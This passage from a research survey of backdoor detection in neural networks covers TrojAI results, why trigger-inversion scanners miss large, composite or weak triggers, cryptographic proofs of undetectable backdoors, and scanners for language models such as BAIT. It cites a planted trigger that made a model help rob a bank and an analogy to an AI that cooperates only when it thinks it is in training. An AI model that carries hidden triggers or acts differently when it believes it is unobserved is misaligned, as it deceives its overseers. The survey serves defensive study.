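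Model size may not be the only reason for the drop from 0.96 in the 2022 object-detection round to 0.75 in the 2023 round, as the report acknowledges. Larger models give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more example models to avoid being misled by chance patterns. But different architectures also show the backdoor to different degrees, and the 2023 round used a wider range of architectures and datasets than the 2022 round, which had two architectures and one dataset.

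### Do detectors work outside the round they were built for?

The teams kept revising their detectors, so Purdue's steady scores between 2020 and 2021 don't show that one detector worked for every round. To see how well each version transferred, the NIST team ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three. The task in all three rounds was image classification.

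Some of the second-round detectors from Purdue's group did well on the second round, but they did much worse on the third and poorly on the fourth. One team's third-round detectors did well on the third round and poorly on the other two. SRI's fourth-round detectors also did poorly on earlier rounds. Only Purdue's group clearly improved. Some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. A new version of a detector may therefore be worse at finding the backdoors that older versions caught.

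The NIST team also looked for overfitting, in which a detector learns peculiarities of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In the fourth round, the first submission from Purdue's group did badly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on both secret sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the secret sets, and it passed the round's threshold.

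Test scores were not much better than holdout scores in the cases examined, so teams had probably not fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. This supports using the official scores to measure performance on new models from the same source, but it provides little evidence about performance on models made by someone else with different methods.

Transferring detectors between domains was even harder. Reese and colleagues report that an image detector often fails on text, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt the same basic technique. The NIST team also could not run older image detectors on the September 2022 models, because changes to a standard programming library had left the detectors unable to load them.

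### Which models are hardest to judge?

For several rounds, the NIST team compared the models that detectors classified correctly with those they got wrong. In September 2022, it examined 96 detector versions from six teams, all of which had passed a minimum score. They correctly classified 87% of models with more than 15 classes and 76% of models with fewer. The difference was similar in the object-detection round of February 2023, at 83% for models with at least six classes and 73% for the others. This may be because methods that look for one unusual class have fewer classes to compare, but the analysis did not test this explanation.

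A model's architecture affected some teams' detection accuracy more than others'. In September 2022, Indiana's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet-50 models, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of models with MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. SRI's detectors did about equally well on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. An average score across architectures can therefore hide a serious weakness on the one a buyer cares about.

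Models that had trained for longer were harder to judge in both object-detection rounds. In August 2022, detectors were correct 87% of the time on models that were more accurate on clean pictures and 79% of the time on less accurate ones, but in February 2023 the figures were 79% and 90%. Many properties of the models varied together, and only one team's detectors passed the usual minimum score in 2023, so these correlations do not show which property caused the errors.

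The amount of poisoning may matter too. In a second network-traffic round in March 2024, detectors correctly classified 94% of the models with at least 15,000 poisoned examples and 62% of those with fewer. The 62% figure comes from only 21 results and has a margin of error of about 21 points.

### What happens when a detector's assumptions fail?

Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger. A large trigger breaks the first assumption, as when Wang and colleagues enlarged their white square. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports relatively low scores for some established inversion methods on a trigger that spreads a wave pattern over the whole image.

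However, large triggers are hard for only some detectors. In TrojAI's September 2022 round, filters applied to the whole image were easier to detect than local patches, and detection accuracy dropped by more than 20% when a backdoored model had no such filter. This analysis pooled all the detectors, including those that examine weights and don't depend on the trigger's size in pixels. The evidence on patch size is inconsistent. The text on the 2022 object-detection round describes larger triggers as easier to find, but its figures show 89% accuracy for models with the smallest triggers and 78% for the rest.

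An inconsistent trigger has no single form that works everywhere. If it changes from image to image, there may be no single mask and pattern for the search to find, or only large ones. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes similar difficulties with composite triggers, which need several parts. TrojAI researchers studied one such trigger in models that answer questions about pictures. The backdoor activated only if the picture contained a patch and the question contained a certain word, so a search through pictures or words alone could miss it. Searching for both parts together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

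When several triggers lead to the same label, a search may not find all of them. Finding one is enough to identify the model as backdoored, and in September 2022 the number of triggers made little difference to detection. But a repair based on a single scan can leave other triggers working, as with the nine squares that Wang and colleagues planted.

The search assumes that every clean image can help, which is false if the trigger works only on some source classes. Suppose a model has 20 equally common classes and a trigger that works on only one of them. On images from the 19 classes other than the target, the trigger succeeds about 5% of the time, so a search that requires 99% success will reject it and move on to larger triggers. Searching each pair of classes separately solves this but takes 380 searches instead of 20. If many labels have backdoors, each search may succeed, but too few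 clean labels remain for the anomaly index to use as a comparison.

A backdoor that works only some of the time is also hard to find by searching for its trigger, because the trigger doesn't meet the search's target success rate. If the defender lowers that target, harmless models can meet it too. In object detectors, the triggers ODSCAN recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50 to 70% of the time, while adversarial patches in clean models could work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks the model's confidence in each changed box. MM-BD also missed weak backdoors, although it doesn't search for a trigger.

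*DeBackdoor* (2025) attributes other detectors' failures to further assumptions. Its tests used models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, with 125 clean and 62 backdoored models for each combination of dataset and attack. ABS assumes that a small group of neurons carries the backdoor, and MNTD assumes that the backdoored models used to train it resemble an attacker's. Neither assumption held for these models. DeBackdoor itself assumes that every backdoor has a trigger with a high success rate, which excludes weak backdoors. The paper also reports that trigger searches on clean models reached success rates close to 100%.

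*Isolate Trigger* and *DeBackdoor* each introduce their own detector, so their comparisons are not independent, unlike TrojAI's, but they can still show where a method fails. *Isolate Trigger* also points out a problem with judging detectors by their accuracy on individual labels. If one label in ten has a backdoor, a detector that never flags anything classifies 90% of labels correctly but finds no backdoors.

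Attackers can also work against the search deliberately, and researchers have trained backdoors with a weaker signal that escaped gradient-based scanners.

### Measuring how far a backdoored model departs from a clean one

Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington offer a more general explanation of why some backdoors are harder to detect than others. They compare the tasks that clean and backdoored models learn, treating each task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. The task distance is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or the share of one that would have to change to turn it into the other.

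Suppose the clean task consists of 100 images, ten from each of ten classes. An attacker adds triggered copies of nine images from outside the target class and gives them the target label. Nine of the backdoored task's 109 examples never occur in the clean task, so the distance is 9/109, or 8.3%. If the trigger works on only one class and the attacker copies the same share of its images, there is only one extra example, and the distance falls to 1/101, or 1.0%. By this measure, a trigger limited to one class is harder to detect even if the defender has time to search every pair of classes.

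The general theorem sets upper and lower limits on the distance. These limits depend on how common the inputs are on which the trigger works, how rare their triggered versions are in ordinary data, how much more often the backdoored task includes those versions, and how different the outputs for them are.

Real backdoors also affect inputs the attacker did not mean to target. A backdoored model may answer differently from a clean model on some images without the trigger. Reese and colleagues call these images side-effect inputs. If five of the 100 clean images in the example are side-effect inputs, 14 of the 109 examples differ from the clean task, and the distance rises to 12.8%.

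The distance also grows if the backdoor tolerates altered triggers. A network trained on a yellow square may also respond to a slightly smaller or paler one, and all images with such variants then add to the distance. This tolerance should help a pixel search, which can succeed by finding any of the variants. By contrast, some backdoors in object detectors responded only to a precise pattern, and ODSCAN had to restrict the possible shapes to find them. TrojAI also made its backdoors more specific by pasting triggers on the wrong classes and keeping the correct labels.

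Task distance leaves out some factors that affect detection. In the example with 109 images, the distance is the same whether the trigger is a small patch or a filter over the whole picture, yet Neural Cleanse is much more likely to find the patch. The theorem bounds only the distance and does not predict any detector's score. A defender also cannot use the theorem to test a model directly, because calculating the distance requires knowing which inputs the backdoored model treats differently from a clean one.

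## Can a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors, but a better detector might have caught them. Cryptographers have asked whether some backdoors would escape every possible detector. For certain kinds of model the answer is yes, if some standard assumptions of cryptography hold.

### What undetectable means

The definition compares two trainers. An honest trainer runs an ordinary training algorithm. A dishonest one runs a different algorithm, which produces a backdoored model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input and change it slightly so that the model's prediction changes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which trainer made a model. If a test D outputs 1 for models it judges to be backdoored, the difference

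|P(D(backdoored model) = 1) − P(D(honest model) = 1)|

must be negligible for every efficient D. The first probability is the share of backdoored models the test catches, and the second is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. If the two are almost equal at every threshold, the ROC-AUC cannot be noticeably above 0.5.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This excludes trying every possible key, because a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values.

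A test can measure accuracy, so an undetectably backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one. Inputs that activate the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### Querying a model and reading its weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, has results for testers who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers, and for testers who can also read its weights.

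| The tester can | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only query the model | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Also read the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Also read the weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, and they are the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, or that lattice problems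 or the planted clique problem are hard, but cryptographers rely on the first two assumptions every day.

The query-only result is stronger than the definition requires. Without the key, no efficient search can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. A tester who inspects the weights might still discover that the model contains a backdoor, because the construction is not designed to hide it there, but would not be able to activate it.

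The results for testers who can read the weights cover far fewer models, only two kinds of network in which the hidden layer's weights are random and not changed by training. For the cosine networks, the attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified the data and every training step would still have to check where the random numbers came from.

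### A shortcut that exists but cannot be found

A scanner measures the smallest change its search finds, which may be much larger than the smallest that exists. Tao and colleagues narrowed this gap with a better search, but the cryptographic results show that no efficient search can always close it.

The clearest case starts with a model trained by an idealised method that guarantees it has no adversarial examples. If an attacker plants the query-only backdoor in this model, every input can be changed slightly to flip its prediction, but no efficient algorithm can find such a change for any input without the key. A failed search for adversarial examples therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust.

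Real models usually have natural adversarial examples, and for these models undetectability implies only that any efficient search gives practically the same results on backdoored and honest models. The search may well find small adversarial changes in both. In the cosine networks, for example, the key is one fixed change that can be added to any input, much like a universal perturbation. The 2022 paper describes this change as far smaller than those that natural adversarial examples require. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples in these networks. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the theorem doesn't show that small changes that cross the boundary are hard to find.

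Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the trainer of a deep network can have an advantage that nobody else can match. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input values into m, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values. The trainer secretly knows a large change that can be added to any input and leaves the output almost the same, which is the reverse of a shortcut.

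The trainer's advantage in finding such pairs grows roughly as 2^(n/m), which is about 10^30 for 100-fold compression, although other terms reduce it somewhat. Even with unlimited time, no test can distinguish backdoored from honest models with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), or 0.1 in this example, ignoring logarithmic factors. Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but no efficient algorithm can find them, and the dishonest trainer's advantage comes from knowing where the pairs are.

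### Defence as a game

A defender who can't detect a backdoor in the model can still try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game in which the trigger is one complete input.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f from an agreed class, such as decision trees of limited size.
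2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f and a random input, or f* and x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and use it to label as many random inputs as needed.

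The trigger has to be random and drawn after f is fixed, because otherwise the attacker could make removing a backdoor look like planting one. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random input. In both cases, the defender would almost always receive a function that outputs 1 for one input, together with an unrelated input for which it outputs 0, so no method could do better than guessing.

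With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If this number is d, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can use d equally common inputs that can have any labels and change the label of just one. The result looks like any other labelling.

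When ε is small, the defender can relearn the function from random examples labelled by the suspect model, then compare the relearned function's prediction for the suspect input with the model's output. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 examples has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. If it includes none, the best known method mispredicts a new label at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. With enough votes, the defender's chance of winning is at least about 98.5%.

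That method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can be defended efficiently. The reverse is not always true. They construct an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, although the proof gives all the programs access to a shared random function.

Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular leaf after 20 questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs reach leaves that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a deep leaf, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

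The attacker wins if the class includes all circuits of reasonable size, which can represent practically any efficient program. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated. Obfuscation scrambles programs so that if two of them do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker needs to change the program's answer for only one input. Even when given that input and the program, an efficient defender can hardly do better than guess whether the program has a backdoor.

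Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated program but that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing requires such a system's trigger to be random.

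### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see, a comparison the paper itself uses. The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 60. The program calculates 7 + 60 = 67 and 5 − 60 = 45, and then 67 + 45 = 12. The user never asks it for 7 + 5 directly, so an error planted there has no effect. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, and taking a majority vote over many random numbers makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

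The same idea works for a model whose true labels are close to a linear function. To classify an input x*, the defender evaluates the model at two random points on a line through x*. If the values are 7 and 11 at distances of 3 and 5 on the same side of x*, extending the linear trend gives 1 at x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so most of the model's values at these points are accurate even if the attacker has tampered with its value at x*.

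The number of queries doesn't depend on the input dimension n, and the defender needs no labelled data. However, small errors grow when the line is extended. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also handle polynomials of degree k by using k + 1 points, but the errors can grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. For n = 100 and k = 2, that factor is 160,000, ignoring constants.

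For another class of functions, called Fourier-heavy, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero weight is substantial. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs have this property. Any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, must have substantial weights on the same parities as the true function. The defender queries the model to find these parities, then uses fresh labelled data to estimate their weights. The resulting model is practically independent of the attacker's choices.

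These guarantees hold for any accurate model, and the defender can test accuracy. They also require the true labels to follow a simple pattern and the inputs to have a known distribution. Nobody has shown that photographs of traffic signs meet these conditions.

A simpler defence averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of an input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that this can neutralise small triggers if the true labels change smoothly. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

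### How much do the theorems say about ordinary poisoned networks?

Most experiments on detectors use attacks that poison a deep network's training data and then train all its layers. None of the undetectability theorems above covers this case. The 2022 paper calls its result for cosine networks a proof of concept, since practitioners normally continue to train a network's random starting weights. It also suggests that data poisoning probably can't be undetectable, because existing defences can find its statistical traces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) acknowledges that a formal proof for modern networks would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which doesn't yet exist.

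Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, do consider ordinary training on poisoned data. They ask whether one detector could work for every possible combination of clean and poisoned data. Even if it had the whole training set and knew the exact distribution of clean data, it would need a training set of at least about

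√(β|X| · ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where |X| is the number of possible examples, α is the allowed error rate and β is the permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with α and β both 0.1, this number has more than 900 digits. If the set of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing against some attack.

Suppose all possible images are equally common in clean data, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret, randomly chosen tenth of them. The clean and poisoned distributions overlap by only 10%. But there are so many possible images that the training set almost certainly contains no image twice, and without repeats the poisoned images look just like clean ones.

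This theorem can be read as showing that no detector is universal, so every detector has to assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues argued the same about triggers that resemble natural features. But a random tenth of all images is very different from a yellow square on a stop sign, and the theorem doesn't show that common attacks go undetected. Pichler and colleagues say explicitly that detection can work in specific scenarios.

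Detection guarantees are also possible in restricted cases. *RPP* (2026) proves that its method detects a poisoned sample if the trigger is larger than a bound, although one term in the bound must be estimated from other data.

Poisoning also limits what an attacker can plant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. The attacker's training procedure must then learn the rule from labelled examples, so poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. A defender with as many examples could run the same procedure and learn to recognise triggers equally well.

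Kaneko tested this with four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both scored 48 to 51%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

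The argument is about reconstructing the rule from known triggers, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have. In a further test, trigger inversion supplied likely triggers, each made up of several pieces of text. These were enough to reconstruct rules with up to eight pieces, but most attempts failed with ten. The result also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights or control the random numbers. An outsider who slips bad examples into a dataset usually can't do either, but a dishonest supplier who trains the whole model can.

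## Do language models show a comparable signal?

A text classifier can have much the same kind of shortcut as an image classifier. A spam filter with a backdoor might let through any message that contains a certain odd word, so adding that word is a short route across the filter's decision boundary. But a language model that writes text has no fixed list of labels. Its output can be any sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), so a scanner cannot search ten or 43 classes in turn and compare them.

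*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists four obstacles to trigger inversion in such models. Text is discrete, one trigger has to work on many prompts, the search has several objectives, and the defender doesn't know the target. Because text is discrete, a search can't change a word gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Trying every phrase is also impractical, since even BERT, a widely used text model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives about 2.8 × 10^13 possible three-token triggers. The target may also be a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that takes different words every time.

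### Searching over mixtures of words

For text classifiers, a Purdue University team dealt with the discreteness of text by searching over mixtures of words. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the team's method, PICCOLO, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It also replaces the step that splits words into tokens with matrix multiplications, so that the classifier can process a mixture of 60% "river" and 40% "invoice". A small change in the probabilities therefore causes a small change in the output. The scanner inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts its probabilities step by step until the classifier mislabels the sentences, just as an image scanner adjusts a mask.

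This search produces a list of likely trigger words, which may not work well on their own if the real trigger is a phrase. PICCOLO therefore also looks for a trace of the shortcut inside the network by testing whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of these words. It examines how the latent features encode the word's presence and whether the final prediction relies on that. PICCOLO doesn't need to compare labels, which helps when a classifier has only "positive" and "negative".

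DBS, from the same team, also mixes tokens, but makes sure that the search ends with real ones. A simple search may settle on a mixture with a little of everything, which isn't a word at all. DBS gives each token i a score z_i and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 they are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing, so the mixture is practically a single token. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work well, because the search gets stuck on real tokens that make poor triggers. DBS lowers the temperature during the search, so the mixture includes many tokens at first and gradually narrows to one.

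For models with a fixed set of outputs, the shortcut seems to be about as useful a signal in text as in images. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, half of them backdoored, and came first in two TrojAI rounds in 2021. DBS was more accurate than four alternatives on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others, and its largest advantage over each alternative was between 12% and 43%. In the five rounds of text tasks between March 2021 and January 2022, Purdue's scores for trigger inversion were all between 0.92 and 0.94, slightly better than its scores for image classifiers. Indiana's ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

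Text classifiers also have natural triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes almost any review towards "positive". Because it is reasonable for a model to respond to such words, the paper proposes excluding those with strong natural ties to the suspected target before the search begins. Its method needs some clean prompts for every possible target response, so it is practical only when there are few possible responses.

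### Searching for the target text

BAIT, Purdue's scanner for language models, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens written so far. Because the poisoned training examples all contain the same target text, the model learns to predict each target token from the ones before it, as well as from the trigger. Given the first target token, it therefore tends to produce the rest even if the prompt has no trigger.

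BAIT uses this as follows.

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and add it after each prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
3. Calculate the probability of every possible next token after each prompt, and average over the prompts.
4. Add the token with the highest average and repeat step 3.
5. If the averages stay high, treat the resulting sequence as a likely target and flag the model.
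6. Otherwise, start again with another token from the vocabulary.

One target in the BAIT team's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" Here are made-up probabilities for a model with this backdoor, using three prompts: how to boil an egg, which river flows through Nantes, and a request for a poem about rain.

| Answer so far | Next token | Egg | River | Poem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | ! | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
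| Michael! | He | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Michael! He | is | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The | rain | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

After "Michael", the model continues the same way whatever the prompt. After "The", it continues with "egg", "Loire" or "rain" depending on the prompt, so no next token has a high average probability across prompts. BAIT scores each sequence based on these average probabilities and flags the model if a score exceeds 0.9.

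The Purdue team proved, under certain assumptions about training, that the average probability of each target token has a lower bound. Averages over only a few prompts are imprecise, so the right token may not have the highest one. BAIT therefore follows several of the tokens with the highest averages at each step and drops sequences that look too uncertain. It needs about one starting point per token in the vocabulary, far fewer than the number of possible triggers.

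This signal resembles a shortcut, since one added token leads many unrelated prompts to the same output. But BAIT adds the token to the answer, and the token comes from the attacker's target output, not the trigger. A long trigger, which is a problem for pixel searches, should therefore make little difference. A detection reveals what the attacker wanted the model to write, but not the trigger that produces it. A clean model might also complete some stock phrases in the same way after any prompt, so a high score could occur without a backdoor.

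Reese and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Three were OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) through the company's service. Five alternative methods, including DBS, averaged 0.61. The team had to adapt these to search for a trigger and a target at the same time. The adapted methods reproduced the exact target text in almost none of the models, so the team gave them credit for partial matches. Their low average shows how hard the joint search is, but it is a weak baseline for BAIT. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives nearly the same averages but describes a larger test, with 153 models, eight architectures and six kinds of attack.

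BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024. It scored 1.00 again on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without adjustment.

### Why did the same programme call detection infeasible?

The summary of TrojAI's final report describes large language models as a security crisis and calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. It attributes this to the number of possible inputs and to triggers that can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The backdoors in the April 2024 round were much simpler, which may explain how BAIT got a perfect score.

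Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target text, and was planted by fine-tuning a model with seven billion parameters. NIST included a backdoored model only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams got perfect scores, so the round was easy for several methods. The BAIT team's own tests also used fixed targets, mostly between 5 and 20 words long. If a backdoor instead makes a model condescending or careless about security, the model's answers have no common first token, so BAIT has no target text to complete. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

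Some of the detectors performed worse on weaker backdoors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took the best detector from each of the four teams and ran it on 12 models from the same source whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing, though 12 models are too few for precise figures. In an earlier round, on question answering, the median score fell by less than 0.05 in the same comparison, although the triggers were much weaker than the official ones. The effect of a weak trigger therefore depends on the task and the detector.

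### Memorised text and attention

The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on memorised text and unusual model behaviour rather than boundary shortcuts. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that language models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner therefore lets the model write text without a prompt, in the hope that pieces of those examples will come out. Memorised text shows what the model was trained on, whatever the distance between ordinary inputs and the target. The scanner also uses changes that appear when the trigger is present, both in the model's next-token probabilities and in its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when producing a new one. It reconstructs the trigger from these signals.

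The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models and did better than BAIT, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code, although that target output has no fixed wording. The method is meant for fixed triggers and may struggle with ones that depend on context.

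A test from September 2026 shows how the first step can fail. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) responds to prompts written in the tone of someone obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, without the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The paper's detection score ranked this text second of the 512, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. Memorisation seems less helpful when the trigger is a topic or tone and the poisoned examples share no exact phrase.

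"Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", a chapter of the TrojAI final report, also looks at attention. Despite its title, the chapter examines planted backdoors. One model normally refused to help rob a bank but agreed when the prompt ended with the word "CalatheaOrnata". The measured attention from the model's answer to that word was high, partly because the researchers added together the attention to the word's seven tokens.

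A second experiment had a better control. The researchers planted the trigger "thick" in one copy of Google's Gemma-2 model and "seriously" in another, so that each copy became condescending when its trigger appeared. On five prompts per trigger, each word received more attention from the copy trained to respond to it than from the other copy or the clean model. A defender cannot make this comparison without knowing the trigger. The chapter also does not establish how common natural backdoors are in language models, which Reese and colleagues say very few studies have addressed.

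Chain-of-Scrutiny is a filter that tests the model's consistency rather than searching for a shortcut. It has the model reason about its answer and treats a conflict between its reasoning and its answer as evidence of a backdoor. The filter needs neither the weights nor the training data.

### Traces in the latent features

Backdoors can leave traces in the latent features of language models, as they do in image classifiers. The Carnegie Mellon team averaged the latent features of inputs that activated a backdoor and subtracted the average for other inputs. The further an input lies along the resulting direction, the more likely it is to activate the backdoor. The team built one of these linear probes for each layer and each trigger in 40 language models and kept the best layer's score. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935.

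A probe could achieve this just by recognising the trigger's last word. As a control, the team added that word alone to clean inputs. The probes then did no better than chance at the input, but they usually reached their full accuracy after about four of the 32 layers. The score depended most on where the attacker had placed the target text in training. It averaged 0.998 when the text came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

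A sparse autoencoder offers another way to examine latent features. It is a second network that translates them into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one recognisable concept. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some entries distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other entries suppressed the switch. The Carnegie Mellon team tried sparse autoencoders on a question-answering model and found no entry that it could attribute to the backdoor.

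These methods need examples that contain the trigger, so they help explain a backdoor that someone has already found. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the harder case where the defender knows the bad behaviour but not the trigger. They focused on triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a change to the latent features that produces the behaviour, then compared it with the entries of a sparse autoencoder to interpret it. This resembles the search for a shortcut in latent space. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

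There is some evidence of a boundary shortcut in models that refuse harmful requests. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a trigger made such models comply. It moved the latent features of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, apparently across the boundary between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. As with images, the shortcut also worked with triggers other than the one that created it, in this case other words that the researchers chose.

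### Natural backdoors in code models

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for natural backdoors in six code language models. They used trigger inversion to find variable or function names that would change a clean model's output. Such names usually don't affect what the program does. For example, when they renamed "id" to "jupyter_eid", the StarCoder model described a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

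They found natural triggers in all the models, but most were weak.

| Task | Success rate of natural triggers |
|---|---|
| Detecting defects in code | 2.8 to 73.8% |
| Summarising code, three smaller models | 1.0 to 22.4% |
| Summarising code, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder | 2.6 to 10.4% |
| Repairing code | 1.2 to 9.1% |

Planted triggers worked almost every time in the defect detectors. Only three of the natural triggers in the table worked on more than half the inputs, all of them in defect detectors. Those models had only two labels to choose from and classified just 60 to 66% of programs correctly, so many of their predictions were probably easy to change anyway. Most of the other triggers would not meet Tao and colleagues' definition for images, which requires a change to work on most inputs.

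The sixth model was GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's summaries, searched the small model for triggers, and tried them on GPT-3.5. One trigger worked 12% of the time, and two failed.

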